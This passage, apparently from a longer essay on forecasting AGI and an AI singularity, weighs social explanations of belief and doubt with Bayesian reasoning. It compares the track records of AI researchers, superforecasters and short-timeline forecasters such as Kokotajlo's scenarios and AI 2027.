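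Both sides can find support in other results. Within months, much smaller competitors were also doing well on ARC-AGI-3. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning team in the foundation's open contest scored 72.56% with a system that anyone can run offline. This suggests that the ability is spreading beyond a few expensive models. But TNW reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra the same score on its general index as the model it replaced. Whether people saw a revolution in September or no change therefore depended on which of the two measures they followed. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, mentions both the later model's perfect score and its users' complaints in its headline.

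The same test result can be seen as a large or a small advance. In late 2025 the median LEAP expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* treats this as a sign that experts were substantially underestimating progress. According to a note beneath the article, the set had only 15 problems. The best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, which is five times as many as any earlier model but two more than all of them together.

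People draw different conclusions from the same score depending on how surprising they would find it if AGI were still far away. Suppose a believer and a doubter both start with a 20% chance of AGI by 2030 (odds of 1 to 4). The believer thinks that learning an unfamiliar game requires general ability, so she considers the ARC-AGI-3 result eight times as likely if AGI is near as if it is not. Her odds rise to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. The doubter remembers Deep Blue and suspects that a narrow method could have produced the result. He considers it only one and a half times as likely, so his probability rises to 27%.

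Both have followed Bayes's rule correctly, and more results of the same kind would move them further apart before bringing them together. They disagree about the eight and the one and a half, figures that come from each person's picture of intelligence. They probably acquired that picture from teachers, colleagues and the past successes and failures they remember best. In this way, social influences can still affect a forecast after someone has considered the evidence carefully.

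Believers and doubters could narrow the gap by agreeing beforehand on what each result would mean, as ARC Prize partly did. But useful tests are becoming scarce. A benchmark can't measure further improvement once models score 100%, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure. Without shared measurements, both sides have to rely more on their own impressions of what AI can do. The developers METR studied were wrong about this even for work they had just finished.

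## Social causes of doubt, and whose forecasts have been accurate

Under Bloor's symmetry principle, anyone who explains belief in an early singularity by social causes should check whether the same kinds of causes explain doubt, and ask for equally good evidence in both cases. Forecasters on both sides have made predictions about AI that have since come true or failed, and comparing these records is fairer than guessing who is biased.

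### Threatened status and dislike of technology companies

Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, a group of philosophers and students, argue in a 2026 essay that many intellectuals oppose AI because of motivated reasoning, accepting weak arguments because they want the conclusion to be true. The group thinks company leaders believe their own hype for the same reason.

Freelance writers, translators and illustrators are losing work to AI. Teachers and editors have to judge text that a machine may have written. If knowledge becomes easy to get, people admired for what they know will lose standing. Many people in these groups already disliked large technology companies, and their dislike grew as the companies' chief executives sided with Donald Trump in 2024 and 2025.

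Someone who is anxious and angry about AI wants reasons to condemn it. Commentators supply those reasons because readers reward writers who confirm what they hope is true. Once most of a person's friends condemn AI, repeating the criticism shows loyalty and disagreeing brings angry replies. Kumar and colleagues think this influences even people whose jobs are safe.

They consider three popular arguments weak: that language models are too unreliable for serious intellectual work, that using them does great environmental damage, and that training them is theft. For example, they estimate that a year of heavy use emits about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide, compared with 14 tonnes for everything the average American does.

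Showing that an argument is weak doesn't explain why people accept it. The essay's best evidence of motive is that critics have been inconsistent. Data centres had existed for decades, but critics began to worry about them only after AI had become unpopular for other reasons. Intellectuals and artists who once defended file sharing and remixes now want strict copyright. But both changes have innocent explanations. Data centres' demand for electricity is growing quickly, which is a good reason to worry more about it. Someone who sided with students against record companies may be following the same principle when she sides with illustrators against AI companies.

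None of the three arguments is about timelines. Threatened status may explain hostility to AI better than it explains doubt about a singularity. A translator who has lost half her clients to machine translation has good reason to resent it, but she would find it hard to deny that it works. People who oppose AI because they fear mass unemployment also assume that it will become very capable.

If threatened status made people expect AGI later, writers, teachers and translators would give later dates than equally well-informed people whose jobs are safe. Kumar and colleagues report no such comparison. The closest one comes from the LEAP panel, where economists, who presumably teach, write or analyse for a living, forecast about the same progress as people in the AI industry.

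Kumar and colleagues repeat the psychologist Paul Bloom's remark that asking academics about ChatGPT is like asking taxi drivers about Uber. Taxi drivers had an obvious motive to call Uber dangerous, but they also knew more than most passengers about insurance and tired drivers. Kumar and colleagues accept that critics of AI may have relevant expertise too. They deny committing the genetic fallacy and answer each argument on its merits.

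### The cost of sounding strange

Reputation gives cautious people a reason to state a later date for AGI than they privately expect, or to avoid the subject. An academic who wrongly predicts AGI by 2028 will face criticism in 2029. Predicting 2070 carries little risk, because if AGI comes early, most of the academic's colleagues will have made the same mistake.

Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), suggested that experts may choose a date partly for what it signals. By predicting a wait of thirty years, for instance, an expert can show support for the research without sounding like someone who expects miracles. This could help explain why so many predictions put human-level AI about twenty years away.

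If people hide views that sound strange, everyone should underestimate how common those views are. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about computers with subjective experience, offers indirect evidence of this. Participants estimated probabilities for when such computers would arrive and guessed the median answer of their own group. AI research and policy experts guessed 32%, but their actual median was 50%. Specialists in digital minds guessed 42%, and their actual median was 50.5%, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

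The AI experts may have been thinking of their whole profession when they guessed. People who answer a survey on digital minds probably take the idea more seriously than colleagues who ignore the survey, so a guess that was right for the profession would be too low for the respondents. Machine consciousness is also probably a more embarrassing subject than AGI.

Whether a forecast sounds strange depends on who hears it. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, compares being a sceptic at a conference on AGI to attending a service of someone else's faith. The economics blogger Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, reports that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about an intelligence explosion, though he has come to doubt that this is the right topic. In such circles, predicting a late date for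 the singularity could hurt a person's standing more than predicting an early one.

A survey could test directly whether reputation affects forecasts by asking the same researchers for a date twice, once anonymously and once for publication under their names. If it does, university researchers should give later dates in public than in private, and people at AGI conferences might give earlier ones.

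### What earlier failures taught

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Deep Blue beat the champion almost thirty years after that deadline. Simon wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

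Simon and Newell were among the leading experts in their field. They had built a program that proved theorems in logic, and they extrapolated from this early success. But similar methods failed on larger problems because the number of possible steps to search grew too quickly. In 1973 a report by the mathematician James Lighthill criticised the field's lack of progress, and the British government cut most of its funding for AI research. In the 1980s companies spent heavily on "expert systems", programs built from rules that specialists supplied, and then lost interest in them. Researchers use the term "AI winters" for the periods of low funding and interest that followed.

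Someone who lost a research post in 1974 may have resolved never to promise human-level AI again and taught students the same caution. If people learned this caution mainly from their own experience, older researchers should expect HLMI later than younger ones. Grace and colleagues found no significant effect of seniority, though their groups were small. Caution passed from teachers to students would not show up in that comparison.

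This caution is more than habit, because the failed forecasts are evidence that leading researchers can sincerely predict human-level AI within about twenty years and be wrong.

### When a debunking argument works

Sceptics often use this history in debunking arguments. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, holds that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. Bayes's rule shows what such an argument has to establish:

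posterior odds = prior odds × (chance of the belief if the forecast is true ÷ chance of the belief if it is false)

Suppose someone thinks superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving by 2035, and then learns that the staff of an AI company believe it will. If the staff own shares and hear the forecast every day at lunch, there might be a 90% chance that they would believe it whether or not it is true. In that case the debunking argument succeeds completely, because the staff's belief is no reason to change the 20% estimate.

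If the staff would believe it with 90% probability when it is true but only 60% when it is false, their belief multiplies the odds by 1.5. The odds rise from 1:4 (20%) to 1.5:4 (about 27%), so their belief is still evidence, though the debunking argument weakens it.

The two chances can differ because today's experiments would probably look different if superintelligence were nine years away than if it were fifty years away, and people who see the experiments may notice. A debunking argument works to the extent that those people would have believed the same thing regardless of the results.

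The table starts from 20% each time. It compares the staff with a group of professors who are inclined to doubt.

| Group | Chance of believing if true | Chance of believing if false | What the group thinks | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who would believe anyway | 90% | 90% | Believes | 20% |
| Staff inclined to believe | 90% | 60% | Believes | 27% |
| Staff inclined to believe | 90% | 60% | Doubts | 6% |
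| Professors inclined to doubt | 40% | 10% | Doubts | 14% |
| Professors inclined to doubt | 40% | 10% | Believes | 50% |

An opinion is the strongest evidence when the person's position made them unlikely to hold it. The professors' doubt lowers the probability that the forecast is right only from 20% to 14%, since most of them would have doubted it anyway, but if they came to believe it, the probability would rise to 50%. This is why many people gave more weight to METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic than to the company's own statements.

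Bias also has a limited effect on this calculation. Even if Ball is right that industry staff are unreliable, at worst their early forecasts provide no evidence either way. The forecasts would be evidence against an early date only if staff were more likely to believe in an early date when it was wrong than when it was right, which would be very odd.

People who use AI at work raise a different objection. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. A reader who used AI every day at work and saw no sign of this asked whether Patel had a "real job" where he did the same. Patel replied that he did use AI daily, and that he had argued for a year and a half that its poor ability to learn made it less productive.

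Ball discounts people for being too close to the industry, and Patel's reader discounted Patel for being too far from ordinary work. Either objection could be fair, but a doubter who used both would exclude most of the people who could tell him he was wrong. Alexander complained that each side assumes the other is biased and it isn't. He also noticed people reasoning that since nobody knows AI will come soon, it must be coming late, or the reverse.

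Almost nobody who makes a debunking argument estimates the two probabilities that Bayes's rule requires, which are the chance that people would believe a forecast if it were true and the chance that they would believe it if it were false. The failed forecasts of Simon and Minsky help with the second, because people believed them. They can't help with the first, because there is no agreed date on which human-level AI, by the AGI and HLMI definitions, arrived. Smaller predictions that have already come true or failed can help with both.

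### The case for a low starting probability

Many sceptics would say their doubt needs no social explanation, because enormous changes are rare, so a sensible person starts with a low probability and asks for strong evidence. Williams gives this as the first general reason for scepticism, since a singularity in the next few years would be the largest and fastest transformation in human history.

People who agree about the evidence can still reach very different forecasts if they started with different probabilities. Suppose two people agree that the evidence of 2026 is twenty times as likely if superintelligence is coming by 2035 as if it isn't. If one started at 20% and the other at 1%, correct calculations would bring the first to 83% and the second to only 17%.

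Believers question the 1% figure. In an interview for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo said that people often call a claim extraordinary when they merely disagree with it. His example was economists who think the economy could never grow by more than 10% a year. Over the long run, the growth rate itself has risen from a far lower level before the Industrial Revolution. He added that very fast growth is physically possible, since grass and rabbits can reproduce in weeks.

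A growing rabbit population soon runs out of grass, so the biological comparison shows only that growth can be fast for a while. Collier gave a better reply, which was that at almost any moment in history, a person would have been right to predict that they would not live through an industrial revolution. A village sceptic who said so every year from 1000 to 1700 would have had an excellent record, but it would have been no help in the following century, when the Industrial Revolution began.

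Kokotajlo accepted that each added speculation makes a story less probable. He and Collier differed mainly over which part of the past to extrapolate from, and history doesn't settle this. A low starting probability is therefore reasonable, but a sceptic should raise it as supporting evidence arrives. Someone who said 1% in 2020 and still says 1% either considers six years of progress uninformative or isn't updating on the evidence.

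### Researchers and superforecasters

AI researchers have a mixed record. In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay. Alexander scored their median dates in 2023 and found six too early and six too late.

In 2022 a mostly new group of researchers answered the same questions and did much worse. By the next year AI had reached nine of the milestones, all earlier than the group expected. The researchers had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. They expected AI to become good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, though a program had already beaten champions in 2019. Three months after the survey, ChatGPT achieved five milestones that they had expected to take between four and ten years.

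Alexander suspected that both groups had named waits that sounded right, perhaps three years for a task that sounded easy and five to ten for a harder one. Those waits happened to be about correct in 2016, so a forecaster can evidently score well once through a habit that suits the period. The median predicted date for a milestone moved three years later between the surveys, half as far as it would have moved if the predicted waits had stayed the same.

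The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that AI experts and superforecasters both predicted too little progress, and that superforecasters underestimated it by more. In the second year the machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 compared the two groups on more subjects. Its 169 participants answered 172 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes how they did on the 38 whose outcomes were known by 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI later achieved.

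| Achievement | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. On this question alone, the evidence favours the experts over the superforecasters by about 3.7 to 1, though the experts also thought that result was unlikely.

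Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

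The superforecasters expected less change than the experts did in both AI and climate technology. As a result, their forecasts were further off than the experts' on AI but closer on climate technology. This is what one would expect if assuming little change usually works but fails when a technology is improving unusually fast. It also suggests that their doubts about AI did not require any particular hostility to it.

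Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events or slow trends. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public.

Participants who were more worried about catastrophic risks by 2100 were about as accurate on these questions as those who were less worried. A harder test of timelines will come in 2030, when the tournament scores whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

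### The volunteers who expect AGI soon

People who expect AGI early also have a forecasting record. The 421 volunteers who took a survey by the AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, gave a median date of 2030 for HLMI. They also predicted the best scores AI would reach on five benchmarks by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score when the survey opened | Forecast | Result |
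|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research tasks | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts were too high on one benchmark, clearly too low on two and almost exact on two. Some were a little easier to make because OpenAI's o3 model raised the starting scores while the survey was open. The results are good for a year in which scores changed so much, and they don't show a general tendency to exaggerate.

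The respondents' forecasts were less accurate for outcomes other than test results. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. If hype had shaped their forecasts, they would probably have guessed too high. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. People who discuss AI every day may overestimate how much others think about it.

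Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant, so a year's predictions gave no reason to prefer either group's timelines.

Even people who follow AI closely can expect too little of it. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reviewed ten predictions in August and judged that one had already failed. The failed prediction was that AI without special training could not play a game such as Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old. In June, Anthropic's Fable had finished such a game in about fifty hours.

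### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, has become the believers' favourite example of a good forecast. *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025), a LessWrong post, scores 35 of its predictions for 2022 to 2024. By the post's yearly figures, 19 were entirely right, nine were partly right or ambiguous, and seven were wrong. (Its row of totals gives eight and six for the last two categories, leaving two predictions unaccounted for.) The share that was entirely right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of sixteen for 2024.

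Before ChatGPT existed, Kokotajlo expected growing excitement about chatbots and American restrictions on chip exports to China. He thought that by 2025 companies would focus more on letting models work longer before answering than on making them bigger, and that the age of the AI assistant would begin in 2026.

He also made several mistakes:

- He dated the chip restrictions to 2024 and an AI that could beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, to 2025. Astral Codex Ten points out that both came in 2022.
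- He expected a flood of AI propaganda and thought that people with different politics would be using separate technology by 2026. He told Collier that he had basically got this wrong, though he thinks the amount of propaganda is hard to measure.
- He thought new factories would end the chip shortage in 2024, but many were late and the shortage continued.
- He expected companies to create AI agents by training language models on games. They used mathematics, programming and web research instead.
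- He expected hundreds of millions of people to be talking to chatbots by 2026, which was too few.

The evaluator spent about an hour scoring the predictions, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who later wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. A stricter or more independent judge might have given lower scores. The technical predictions seemed more accurate to the evaluator than the predictions about society.

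Luck is harder to rule out, since people discuss this scenario because it did well. If a hundred people had written scenarios in 2021, each with a 3% chance of doing this well by luck, there would be a 95% chance that at least one did. Few people wrote anything as detailed, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation, though Kokotajlo told Collier that he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years.

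*AI 2027* is a fairer test, since many people read it before anyone knew whether its predictions would come true. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress overall was slower than in the scenario, although OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. AI had also sped up research less than predicted, which matters most because the scenario's intelligence explosion depends on that speed-up. METR's later finding at Anthropic suggests that some of this gap has since closed.

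In April 2026, *AI 2027 Tracker*, a LessWrong post, classed 27 of the scenario's 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track. Only 14 of the 27 were confirmed, and "on track" is a judgement about future events. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already found thousands of unknown software flaws, an ability that the scenario gave to a model about a year later, in early 2027.

### Why good test scores don't settle the larger question

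A forecaster can predict every benchmark score correctly and still be wrong about a singularity. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades. Epoch AI says an important difference between him and Lifland is how much they think benchmark scores reveal about progress towards HLMI. Two people who disagree about this could make the same forecast for next year's scores, and the results would not show whose view of HLMI is right.

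Benchmarks are easier than the work they represent. RE-Bench tests machine-learning research, but its tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, and few of them require doing several things at once. A researcher at an AI company works with millions of lines of code, often on problems where it takes weeks to find out whether an idea has worked. A model could match human experts on RE-Bench long before it could replace them.

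A capable system changes society only if companies can afford it, customers trust it and governments allow it. Someone in 1995 could have predicted the speed of home internet connections in 2010 almost exactly without foreseeing how people would use them.

Forecasters also have much less practice with social questions, since nobody has seen a society respond to superintelligence. The closest records are of forecasts about revenue, propaganda and public concern, which forecasters who did well on technical questions often got wrong. They overestimated some and underestimated others, so a reader can't correct for the mistakes just by moving the predicted dates later.

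Patel once said that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI largely agreed, with revenue as a possible exception. Customers were paying for AI because it was useful, and their spending grew almost fivefold in a year, faster than even most people with short timelines had expected.

### Granting the direction and disputing the speed

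Some sceptics still reject the expectation entirely. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, states that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. In November 2026, Williams defended a different position, which he calls "responsible AI scepticism". He accepts that AI is improving rapidly and that machines could in principle do whatever human brains do. He cites the superforecasters' 2.3% and Kokotajlo's first scenario as evidence that the people with the wildest expectations have forecast capabilities better than many of their critics have.

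Williams counts the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan among the responsible sceptics, who don't call current models fancy autocomplete or confidently announce that progress is about to stop. He thinks their best arguments show at most that AI will improve itself more slowly than believers expect, that superintelligence will be less powerful and more uneven, and that society will change more gradually. He considers none of these arguments conclusive, so he thinks sceptics have to allow that the believers may be right, and that governments should give that possibility a lot of weight.

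Threatened status doesn't explain this kind of doubt well. Williams, the philosopher from whom Kumar and colleagues borrowed the idea of a market in convenient arguments, writes for a living. If he only wanted to protect his standing, he could have used the popular arguments that AI is useless, but he rejects them and concedes much of the believers' case.

His position is vague, a weakness critics also find in some promises about AGI. "Slower" could mean that AI takes over most AI research in 2031 or in 2060, and the difference matters to someone choosing a career or writing a law. The AI Futures Project has forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and that forecast could be proved wrong within thirteen months. A sceptic would take a comparable risk by giving the same event a 10% chance by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance by 2045.
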